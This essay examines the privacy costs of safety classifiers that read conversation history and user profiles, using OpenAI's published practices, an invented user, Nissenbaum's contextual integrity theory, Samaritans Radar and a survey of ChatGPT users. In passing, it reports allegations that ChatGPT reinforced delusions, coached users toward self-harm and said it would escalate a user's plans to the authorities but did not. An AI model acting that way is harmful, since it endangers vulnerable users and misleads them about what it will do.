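# Privacy costs of context-rich safety monitoring of AI conversations

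## What safety monitors read and why they are given more context

Companies that offer AI chatbots check people's conversations for signs of danger, mostly with a program called a safety classifier or monitor. It reads a conversation and scores it for a defined risk, such as suicide, violence or use of the chatbot for crime. The simplest monitors read one message at a time. Context-rich monitoring adds the rest of the conversation, earlier conversations, or facts about the user such as age. This can reveal a danger that no single message shows, but it also means the company's safety system processes more personal information about every user, and very few users are in danger or pose a danger to others.

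OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described its monitoring in a series of posts since August 2025. The posts are the company's own account and give no thresholds or error rates for the classifiers, but they show how the parts of the system work together.

### From a message to a flag

The text goes to the classifier first. OpenAI writes in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, while the user is still chatting. A classifier learns from labeled examples and outputs a score for how strongly new text resembles the dangerous examples. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools used alongside the classifiers, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

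The operator picks a threshold, and when a score passes it, the system produces a flag, a signal that the conversation may need action or review. Companies sometimes set the threshold wrong. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some content its system should have blocked had reached users, usually because the classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

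The mildest consequence of a flag is a changed reply. The system may block the answer ChatGPT was about to give, or pass the sensitive part of the conversation to a different model that handles distress better. A flag can also lead to human review, in which trained reviewers at OpenAI look at the flagged material, the surrounding conversation, and any pattern of behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it, or find a violation serious enough for a ban. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal it. A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation. If OpenAI then sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. The company says it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown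 of the figure.

Human reviewers already work with context. OpenAI's reason is that automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. But reviewers open the surrounding conversation only after a classifier flags it, which affects few people. Giving the classifier that context means processing it for everyone, before there is any reason to suspect them.

### How often the flags are right

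Prevalence, one of four measures that describe how well a monitor does, is the share of users or conversations in which the risk is present. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a looser definition that includes implicit indicators as well as explicit ones. OpenAI warns that both figures may change materially as its methods improve.

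Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real cases. The last two are easy to mix up, but a monitor can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision. There are so many harmless conversations that flagging even a tiny fraction of them can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

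Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. With the same classifier and the same information, the operator can only reduce missed cases by accepting more false positives, or the reverse. Better information might reduce both, which is the technical case for giving monitors more context.

### Five levels of context

In an invented example, a user named Robin tells a chatbot, "Two boys in my class filmed me crying and posted it." The chatbot replies with sympathy. Robin writes, "I can't do another week of this," and a little later asks, "What time does the building empty out on Fridays?"

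A monitor that reads only the single message has just the question about the building. That question doesn't justify a flag, since a parent, a cleaner, or someone who wants to book the hall might ask it.

The whole conversation shows that Robin, who asked the question, is humiliated and close to giving up. Robin may just want to leave without meeting the two boys, but may also be looking for an empty building in which to attempt suicide, or for a moment to confront the boys with no adults around. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different next to earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that before a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, a student asked ChatGPT how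 many people he would have to kill to become notorious. He allegedly also asked when the student union was busiest, which any new student might want to know.

Earlier conversations can make a message look more or less dangerous. If Robin had asked in a separate chat ten days before how the attacker in a past school shooting got inside, the question about Fridays would look like planning. If that chat had instead been about a counselor's advice to keep out of the boys' way, Robin would seem to be following the advice. OpenAI now carries some of this context from one chat to the next in short notes about earlier warning signs, which it calls safety summaries.

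Account behavior is the record of how someone has used the service over time, including earlier bans or a second account opened after a ban. Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A past pause on Robin's account would make the Friday question more worrying. A year of chats about recipes and spreadsheets would make it less so, although someone with no record of misuse can still be in despair.

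A user profile supplies demographic context, such as age, gender, income or health, whether the user stated it or the provider inferred it. Robin's phrase "my class" is ambiguous without Robin's age. If Robin is 15, a bullied pupil is asking, and an adult probably ought to know. If Robin is 34, the class is likely the one Robin teaches, and the question may be about reaching the parking lot unseen. Knowing a user's age helps a monitor determine who is speaking and what help would suit them, but it is much less useful for judging what they intend.

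A provider can use any combination of these levels, in any order. Under rules OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts to be under 18, even if that person's chats show no violent intent, according to Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) notes that the teen restrictions apply even to a question that "appears harmless". Such a rule combines a profile with a single message and doesn't use the chat history. The announcement also restricts detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for all users, whatever their age or reason for asking. This rule requires no information about the user, but it gives historians and journalists less detail too.

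### A person at risk, a person who threatens, an unsafe reply

Providers use monitors for three purposes that public discussion tends to conflate. One is to detect users who may themselves come to harm. The useful response is to help them, such as by suggesting a crisis line, replying more calmly, or perhaps contacting someone close to them. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It says it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

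A monitor that looks for users who threaten others or misuse the model treats the user as a suspect. OpenAI sends these conversations to a separate team that can ban accounts, and it may refer them to the police. Its criteria for a referral are flexible, because a person can pose an imminent threat without typing all of the target, means and time. Flexible criteria make context more valuable, since reviewers have to infer what the user left out, but they also leave more room for mistakes. A mistake can send the police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

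Judging whether the assistant's reply is safe for this user is a different task, because the machine wrote the text being judged. A context-blind judgment considers only the reply, while a context-aware one also considers the person and what came before. The sentence "Most people have left by five" is harmless on its own but may be dangerous to tell Robin. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says, in high spirits, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A friendly, curious answer could reinforce the delusion. Even experts do not fully agree on which replies are safe. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

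The difference matters for privacy. A provider can deal with an unsafe reply by writing a better one, without anyone outside the chat learning anything about the user. The other two jobs end in a claim about a person, which staff may then read and pass on. Success at one job also doesn't carry over to the next. A monitor that is good at recognizing despair may be poor at telling a threat from a bad joke.

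### Why providers are adding context now

OpenAI says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. It has also found that ChatGPT's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. A monitor that reads only the latest message is poorly suited to detecting this decline.

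The other pressure comes from courts and prosecutors. In early 2026, Kentucky sued the companion service Character.AI, the first suit by a US state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida sued OpenAI and a group of states began investigating the company. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against it under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is hurting kids* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and age-specific protections (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging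 ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The allegations may all date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

It is hard to establish how far the suits caused the new monitoring. Bloomberg Government reported in May that some chatbot companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for investigations. OpenAI published its first long account of its safeguards on August 26, 2025, the same day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. Its October 2026 measures came 16 days after the eight states filed, but it had announced its work on context across conversations in May, months before those suits. The clearest link is that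 OpenAI cited its age prediction and its tools for parents when it answered the multistate investigation, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A company that has to show prosecutors what it has done to protect children depends largely on knowing which users are children.

The same prosecutors also object to OpenAI's data collection. Florida accuses the company of collecting private information about people's health, finances, relationships and children, and of collecting minors' data without parental oversight. The complaint also objects that ChatGPT does not verify ages and alerts parents to worrying conversations only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in "limited situations". It cites a man who died by suicide after ChatGPT told him it would escalate specific, imminent plans to the authorities. The state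 says it did not do so. Florida is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. ConsumerAffairs reported in *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* that Arkansas and Montana also allege unlawful collection of minors' data, and that the multistate investigation covers the company's use of consumer information.

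A state can consistently want companies to use less data for training and personalization and to give more attention to children in danger. But a company cannot verify an age or warn a parent without handling more information about the child, and it has to check adults too to find out which users are children.

Robin told a chatbot about a humiliation to get an answer. Context-rich monitoring may pass those words to a second program, combine them with last week's chat and an estimate of Robin's age, and in some cases show the result to a company employee Robin doesn't know, a parent or the police. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Evaluating context-rich monitoring therefore means asking whether these flows fit the norms people bring to a conversation with a chatbot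 and, where they don't, whether the harm they prevent can justify them.

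## Describing a monitoring flow and testing it against norms

Contextual integrity began as an attempt to explain why people object to some uses of information that was never secret. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that surveillance in public can violate privacy, even though anyone may look at a person in the street. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, rejected two common definitions of privacy, as control over personal information and as limits on who has access to it, and argued that people care most about whether information "flows appropriately".

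This means that a chatbot provider doesn't necessarily commit a breach by passing a conversation to another program, since many transfers are harmless and expected. But a transfer can still be a breach even though the provider already had the conversation.

### How to describe a flow and judge it

In the theory of contextual integrity, social life consists of contexts such as health care, education and friendship. Each has its own roles, activities, purposes and norms, written or unwritten, about who may tell what to whom. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes an information flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). When a patient tells a doctor about a symptom, the patient is both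 subject and sender, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the patient has good reason to be angry because the sender and recipient have changed and the doctor has broken confidentiality.

The parameters help expose changes that people overlook. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the transmission principle, even if passers-by can see the same people, because people in the street can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through the camera. Similarly, one company that records ten of your shopping trips learns much more than ten shoppers who each glance into your cart on a different day.

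To judge a new practice, an evaluator describes the flow, compares it with established norms and presumes a breach where they differ. A good enough case for the new flow can overturn that presumption. The evaluator considers who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. The third consideration is the theory's own contribution. Medical secrecy, for example, also protects people other than the patient, since people who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then infect others. The same purposes can also count against the patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials. Nissenbaum (2007) accordingly presented the theory as a framework for evaluating flows, not as a full definition of privacy.

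Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum put the descriptive half into formal logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). In simplified form, their rule for a context is:

send(p, q, m) ∧ contains(m, s, t) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φⱼ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻)

Here p sends q a message m, which contains information of type t about a subject s. Each positive norm φ⁺ allows a flow between people in certain roles, and each negative norm φ⁻ sets a condition the flow must meet. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm allows it and it satisfies every negative norm. The conditions can refer to earlier or later events. For example, one US health privacy rule lets a provider give patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has already approved. A rule for chatbots might let staff receive a conversation only if a classifier has already flagged it. A computer can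 check a log of messages against such rules, but people still have to decide whether the rules are good.

### The same words, sent to two places

Robin, the invented user, asks a chatbot when the building empties on Fridays. In the answering flow, Robin sends this question to the chatbot to get an answer. In the monitoring flow, the provider sends the same question to a safety classifier, together with earlier conversations and an estimate of Robin's age.

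| Parameter | Answering flow | Monitoring flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Robin, as a user with a question; the two boys | Robin, as someone who may be in danger or dangerous; the two boys |
| Sender | Robin | The provider |
| Recipient | The assistant | The safety classifier, and reviewers if it flags the conversation |
| Type of information | What Robin wrote in this chat | The same words, earlier chats and an estimated age |
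| Transmission principle | Robin chooses to write, in order to get an answer | The provider passes the data on automatically, for every user, under its terms of service |

Four parameters clearly change. The fifth, the subject, is still Robin, but in a different role. Since the theory describes people by their roles, a strict reader could say that all five change. The two boys who filmed Robin are also subjects of both flows, although they may never have used the chatbot or agreed to its terms.

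Much of this change happens even without added context. When a monitor reads only the question about Fridays, the monitoring flow already has a different sender, recipient and transmission principle from the answering flow. Adding context mainly changes the type of information. It also changes the terms on which Robin shared the older messages, which were written to get help with last week's problem and are now used to help judge today's. Someone can therefore accept a monitor that checks each message on its own but object to one that also reads older messages.

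A company that looks for people in danger is acting in a different role from one that answers questions, even if users' words never leave the company. A provider might object that no information has flowed, because it already had the words and has only used them again. Nissenbaum's definition of flow as the passage of information from party to party gives this objection some support. Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, for use, and with it the objection fails, because monitoring puts the words to a different use. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", because a company takeover can give the buyer data that the other company could not simply have handed over.

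Providers rarely describe their monitoring this precisely. A statement such as "We use your data to keep people safe" gives a purpose but leaves out who receives the data, what kinds of data they receive, and under what conditions. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) warns that an analysis with a missing or vague parameter is inconclusive.

### A chatbot has no settled norms

Whether these changes amount to a presumed breach depends on the norms of the setting, and chatbots are too new and varied to have settled norms. When search engines posed the same problem, Nissenbaum compared them to libraries, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should keep queries confidential too.

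Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that carrying norms over from another context undermines the theory's own justification, which is that norms deserve respect because they grew up in a particular context and serve its purposes. The choice of comparison can also decide the result. A search engine resembles a library, but it also resembles a newspaper or the Yellow Pages, which have norms of open access. Even an evaluator who settles on the library has to choose between librarians' code of confidentiality and the USA Patriot Act, which gave the government access to borrowing records after the September 11 attacks.

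Diamantis shows in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that comparing a new technology to a familiar setting can carry over unwelcome norms. Libraries ask for identification before they lend a book, so if we treat a search engine as a library, Google could demand a driver's license before a search. A similar demand is plausible for chatbots, since Florida already faults OpenAI for not verifying ages.

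Whether the monitoring flow seems acceptable depends heavily on what people compare chatbots to. If a chatbot is like a search engine, Robin's question is a query. Under the library norm, a program could check the query and show a crisis line, since nobody else learns anything, but keeping weeks of queries to build a picture of Robin would break confidentiality. Search companies' own practice is much looser, and by that standard a monitor that analyzes past queries is hardly new. Because these standards conflict, the comparison mostly shifts the dispute to which one search engines should follow.

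The diary comparison is the strictest, because nobody but the writer should read a diary. Monitoring even one entry is a breach, and reading back through earlier ones is worse. But Robin wanted a reply, which a diary can't give, and so accepted that something would process the words. The comparison fits people who use a chatbot to think out loud better than it fits people who want to know when a building closes.

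If Robin had told a friend about the bullying ten days earlier, on the other hand, Robin would expect the friend to connect it with the question about Fridays, and might be hurt if they didn't. This supports letting the assistant, which is the friend in this comparison, use past conversations, but it doesn't support letting the classifier use them. Nissenbaum mentions the anger people feel when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage. A friend who sent every conversation to a stranger for assessment would be doing much the same, although most people would forgive a friend who called for help in an emergency.

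The therapist comparison is the most favorable to context-rich monitoring. Therapists keep notes between sessions, know their clients' ages and histories, and assess risk as part of the job. They also break confidentiality when someone is in serious danger. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, consider an AI psychotherapist that has to decide when to do this. It can err by breaking confidences needlessly or by failing to warn people. Clients who can't tell when it will report them may say less, which makes the therapy worse. A provider that relies on the therapist's exception for danger should also accept the therapist's duty of confidentiality the rest of the time. People who see a therapist also know they are being assessed, while Robin may have chosen a chatbot to avoid that.

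The verdicts differ most on the added context. A friend or therapist may use what Robin said last week, but a librarian shouldn't, and nobody should read the diary at all. The verdicts on disclosure are more consistent. Unless search companies' own practice sets the standard, none of the four comparisons supports routinely passing Robin's words to outsiders when nobody is in danger.

A provider could exploit the disagreement by presenting its product as a friend in advertisements and as a search engine in court. Diamantis expects companies to be good at this, because they design the setting, write its terms and can afford better lawyers than their users. Users may be unsure themselves. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, notes that social media mix friendship, work and public debate until people no longer know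 which norms apply. A single chat can do the same, as Robin's does when it starts as a confession and ends as a request for opening hours.

One solution is to attach the norms to what the user is doing rather than to the product. Diamantis quotes an earlier article in which Nissenbaum argued that customers can expect the same rules from a bank online, by phone or at a branch. By that reasoning, the norms of a confession still apply to it even if the next message is about a recipe. This is sensible, but the provider would have to work out what the user is doing, which again requires reading the conversation.

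By 2019 Nissenbaum had also concluded that an evaluation doesn't need an older practice for comparison. An evaluator can describe the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. Prégent doubts that this is enough, because a disruptive technology unsettles a setting's purposes as well as its norms. She thinks the theory can judge such a technology only in retrospect. I think she is right that no one can reach a verdict from today's norms of chatbot use, but an evaluator can still show what the verdict depends on.

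Context-rich monitoring could most help the few people in danger and those they might hurt. It also gives the provider some protection from lawsuits. Everyone else has their conversations processed, and some are wrongly flagged. The monitoring is less fair if it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and it limits freedom of thought if people stop asking about dark subjects. If a chatbot is valuable because people can be candid with it, a monitor that makes them less candid undermines the purpose of the setting it is supposed to protect. The monitor may also miss real cases, since a person who expects to be reported may stop mentioning suicide. Whether the monitoring is justified therefore depends largely on how many real cases the added context reveals and how many people it discourages from speaking openly.

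### What the monitor infers

The most sensitive information in the monitoring flow may be what the provider infers about Robin from the conversation. The provider may estimate from Robin's phrasing that Robin is 15, and the classifier turns the whole exchange into a suicide risk score. Nissenbaum compares such inference to a food chain, in which analysts produce higher-order data from lower-order data. The retailer Target, for example, inferred from shopping records which customers were pregnant.

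Nissenbaum argues that obtaining data properly doesn't leave a company free to use whatever it can infer from that data, though companies commonly assume it does. People expect medical confidentiality for a diagnosis of heart disease, and that expectation doesn't disappear because a fitness company can predict the disease from weight and exercise, so the norms for step counts don't automatically apply to the prediction. Sometimes what companies can infer from data justifies stricter rules for the data itself, much as the US government proposed in 2011 to register large purchases of ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertilizer, because terrorists had made bombs from it.

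Robin's risk score is closer to a health assessment than to a chat message, and it needs its own norm. Robin's willingness to tell the chatbot about the humiliation doesn't settle who may see the score. This is true even though the provider defined the category "high risk" itself. Nissenbaum gives the example of "rural everlasting", a data brokers' label for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. She treats it like a natural category such as heart disease, because companies use both to treat people differently.

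The theory is harder to apply to raw signals such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which Nissenbaum calls data primitives and which mean little to people until someone interprets them. The times when Robin types might reveal sleepless nights, but hardly anyone has a norm about timestamps, and people can't meaningfully consent to the use of data whose significance they don't understand. Nissenbaum didn't offer a solution, but did offer the principles that companies should open such inferences to inspection, answer for the results, and bear the burden of proving that they do no harm, including to the "unlucky false positives".

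### If no person reads the conversation

Most conversations pass through a safety classifier without any person seeing them. Providers could argue that nobody loses privacy in those cases, and some philosophers would agree. Register and colleagues cite Kevin Macnish, who argues that a camera doesn't access a person's information just by recording it. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a person or machine acquires information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. If machines have only weak access, a classifier that flags nothing would intrude about as much as a spam filter, and an AI therapist with well-secured records could even improve privacy, because clients could get help without another human learning their secrets.

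The opposite answer is that a program can be a recipient like any other. Register and colleagues include systems in their definition of a receiver, and point out that an algorithm can refuse someone a mortgage without human involvement. A monitor can likewise block an answer or pause an account before anyone reviews the case. The assistant is also a program, so if only human readers count, Robin's words to the assistant aren't a flow either, and the theory doesn't cover some of the most private things people write.

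The claim that nothing has understood the conversation also becomes weaker as monitors improve. Register and colleagues discuss a view on which semantic understanding is enough for strong access, and AI systems may have such understanding without being conscious. Providers add context so that the monitor can judge what a person means rather than just match words. If they praise the monitor for understanding Robin's situation, they can hardly claim that nothing has understood it. On a different view, strong access depends on conscious experience, and this argument would fail.

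In the formal version, whoever writes the rules has to decide whether the classifier counts as an agent that can receive messages. I think it should, because the provider's decision to send Robin's history to a risk assessor needs justification whether the assessor is a person or a program. The lack of a human reader still matters for the evaluation, since it spares Robin the embarrassment of a stranger reading about the video and prevents gossip. It does less to limit the consequences of a wrong score. It also does less to reduce self-censorship, because users don't know which message would bring in a human reviewer.

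### Samaritans Radar

On October 29, 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a well-known helpline for people in distress, launched a free tool for this kind of monitoring called Samaritans Radar. Anyone with a Twitter account could sign up. The tool then scanned the public tweets of everyone that person followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber with advice on how to respond, but it did not tell the person who wrote the tweet. A few thousand people signed up, and through them the tool monitored more than a million accounts.

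Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public and the subscriber could have read them anyway. Critics replied that the tool could alert a stalker or a bully when the target was most vulnerable. Some people with mental illnesses, who used Twitter to support one another, said they would lock their accounts or stop writing about how they felt. Samaritans offered an opt-out but suspended the tool on November 7, nine days after launch, and never brought it back.

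The five parameters explain the protest better than a view of privacy as secrecy does, because Radar revealed nothing secret. The subject was the same, and the recipient already followed the author, but the sender was now a charity's software, and the information included a new judgment that the author might be suicidal. The transmission principle had also changed, from followers possibly noticing a tweet to an automatic alert sent without the author's knowledge. The tool also discouraged conversations in which people were helping one another, which threatened a purpose of the setting. An evaluator could have seen most of this before the launch.

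Richer context would have fixed only part of the problem. Radar used almost no context, and a tool that read whole conversations might have recognized more jokes and song lyrics. But it would still have sent alerts to subscribers without the author's knowledge, and it would have analyzed more of everyone's tweets to do so. Chatbot monitoring is less intrusive in one way, because a provider doesn't let just anyone sign up for alerts about a user's distress, but more intrusive in another, because the conversations it reads were never public. The protest also doesn't prove that Radar was wrong on balance, since the people who complained may not have represented all Twitter users, and nine days was too short to learn whether the alerts had helped anyone.

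### Objections to the theory

Critics have long complained that contextual integrity favors existing custom. Van de Poel argues that norms can survive because they suit the powerful, and that a technology can make an injustice worse without breaking any norm, in which case the theory's comparison with existing norms would miss the harm. New problems may also need new norms quickly. This last point has some force here, because the norm of leaving private writing alone developed around diaries, which couldn't reply, and a presumption in its favor could delay help for a suicidal teenager who confides only in an AI.

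van de Poel also discusses a defense of the presumption by the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who invokes the rule known as Chesterton's fence: don't tear down a fence until you know why someone put it up. Nissenbaum defends it on the ground that an established norm usually represents a "settled accommodation" between different interests. She concedes that critical theorists may find this naive, but hopes that the evaluation will expose unjust customs as well as protect good ones. The reply works only if evaluators actually carry out that step. For monitoring, it means that they should question the old norm of silence as seriously as the new flow.

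A preference for custom can also favor the monitor. Diamantis warns that a company can change its practices in steps too small to provoke a protest, until users regard the result as normal and the presumption in favor of custom protects it. He quotes Nissenbaum's admission in her 2010 book that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts". A monitor could expand this way, reading single messages at first, then whole conversations, then notes from earlier conversations and an estimate of the user's age. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing each version with what users expected before the first change, rather than with the previous version. Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better, and allows that contextual integrity may still be the best available.

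He and Prégent also object that evaluators can reach whatever result they like, because the theory lists many values and doesn't rank them. Two honest people could agree on every fact about Robin's case and still disagree about whether a small chance of preventing a death outweighs the loss of candor for everyone else. I don't think any theory of privacy can remove that disagreement, but describing the flow precisely at least helps people see what they disagree about.

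A more recent complaint is that researchers misapply the theory to language models. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that used it. Seven specified all five parameters correctly, but none of the nine tested flows against actual privacy norms, using substitutes such as laws or people's stated preferences instead. None mentioned the step of evaluating whether a flow that breaks a norm might be justified. Models can also change their answer about whether a flow is appropriate when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, and none of the studies controlled for this.

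Some of this work is useful if researchers describe it accurately. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language models check cases against European data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and let them answer "not sure". Nearly all the test cases lacked facts that could change the verdict. For example, a user's consent to ChatGPT's terms may look valid until we learn that the user is a child under 13 in the European Union. Li and colleagues accurately describe what they measured as legal compliance. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't object to partial uses of the theory as long as researchers don't claim to have measured privacy in its full sense.

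Their distinction between laws, preferences and norms matters for anyone assessing a monitor. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, but the rule serves the purposes of health care. Terms of service that permit monitoring therefore don't show that it is appropriate, nor does a survey in which users object show that it is wrong. The survey is still evidence of what people expected when they started typing, which an evaluator needs to know before presuming a breach.

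## Finding out what users expect

To tell whether monitoring breaks a norm, an evaluator needs to know what people like Robin expected when they typed. Asking whether they value privacy is nearly useless, because almost everyone does. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, whose agreement that privacy is important averaged 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who agrees may be happy for a hospital to see their chats but furious if an advertiser does, or may object to both. Tran and colleagues used a factorial vignette survey to distinguish such cases.

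### How a vignette survey works

A vignette is a scenario of a few sentences with blanks, which a computer fills at random from lists of options the researchers wrote. In every vignette in this survey, someone had received the reader's ChatGPT conversations. The blanks covered seven recipients (including a hospital, a government agency and a big tech company), three locations, eight purposes and five kinds of content. Three more blanks covered safeguards: whether the reader had agreed in advance, had only been told, or knew nothing; whether the conversations were anonymous; and whether software had removed identifying details.

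These options make 10,080 scenarios, so each person rated a random 30. If a study varies only a few details, everyone can rate every combination. In *Assessing Acceptance and Privacy Preferences of Third-party Financial Data Sharing* (2026), 500 people with bipolar disorder did this for the sharing of financial data. Tran and colleagues asked for two ratings of each vignette from 0 to 100, one on whether it was an appropriate use of the reader's data and one on whether it would concern them. That produced 9,000 ratings of each kind.

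Random assignment makes the ratings comparable. The vignettes that mention a hospital and those that mention an insurer contain roughly the same mix of purposes and safeguards, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come from the recipient. A linear mixed model estimates all these differences together. In simplified form:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖxᵢⱼₖ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is person i's rating of vignette j. xᵢⱼₖ is 1 if detail k appears in the vignette and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the number of points that detail adds or removes compared with a reference option. β₀ is the expected rating when every blank has its reference option. uᵢ accounts for some people rating everything harshly, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder.

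### What the ChatGPT users objected to

In the reference scenario, a US hospital received all of a person's conversations, with their consent, to improve the experience of using AI. The data was anonymous and contained no identifying details. Even with these protections, the scenario's expected appropriateness was 41, below the neutral point of 50. The estimates below show how much some other options changed the ratings.

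| Change from the reference scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Told about the collection, but not asked | −0.37 (not detectable) | +0.23 (not detectable) |
| Not told | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 (not detectable) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Purpose: assessing mental health | −0.95 (not detectable) | +1.02 (not detectable) |
| Purpose: fighting terrorism | −1.41 (not detectable) | +0.50 (not detectable) |

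The three safeguards had detectable effects, but recipient, purpose, content and location did not. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedures than about who gets the data. They also stress the value of asking in advance, although their estimates show almost no difference between asking people and telling them.

The effects of the procedures are small, so the conclusion about them needs some care. Removing all three safeguards would lower the expected rating by about 7.5 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 31. The estimated effect of fighting terrorism is also slightly larger than that of anonymity. It is not statistically significant because each of the eight purposes appeared in only about an eighth of the vignettes, which makes the estimate less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 3.6 points to a rise of 0.8,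 which rules out a strong average dislike of the purpose but not a mild one.

An average can also hide strong reactions that cancel out. Contextual integrity predicts that people judge the recipient and purpose together, so they may accept a hospital assessing someone's mental health but be outraged if an insurance company does it. The model gives each recipient one effect across all purposes, so it could miss such differences. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false findings.

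Some respondents may have read too fast. In a pilot, the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each vignette. The survey took noticeably longer and people liked it less, which suggests that some had been spending less time than that. The researchers dropped the rule and instead excluded anyone who finished the whole survey in less than nine minutes. Skimming tends to shrink every estimated effect, including those of the safeguards. The sample also had too many men, Democrats and college graduates to represent the country. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices, reports that ratings varied sharply with recipient and purpose, but the original estimates don't support that.

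The survey also shows what people compare chatbots to. Eighty-two percent of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as their browsing history. Almost all (96%) used ChatGPT to search for information. Of the four comparisons in the previous section, the search engine fits these results best, though the ranking only measures how sensitive people think the data is, not which uses they would allow.

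### The purpose missing from the survey

A provider's own safety monitoring was not among the eight purposes. Assessing mental health and fighting terrorism come close, but in every vignette someone had shared the conversations with a recipient such as a hospital or a government agency. In safety monitoring, the recipient is usually a program run by the company that already holds the conversations, and nobody else sees them unless the program raises a flag. People might find this much more acceptable than the sharing in the vignettes, or they might find it worse because the program checks every user and a flag can lead to police involvement.

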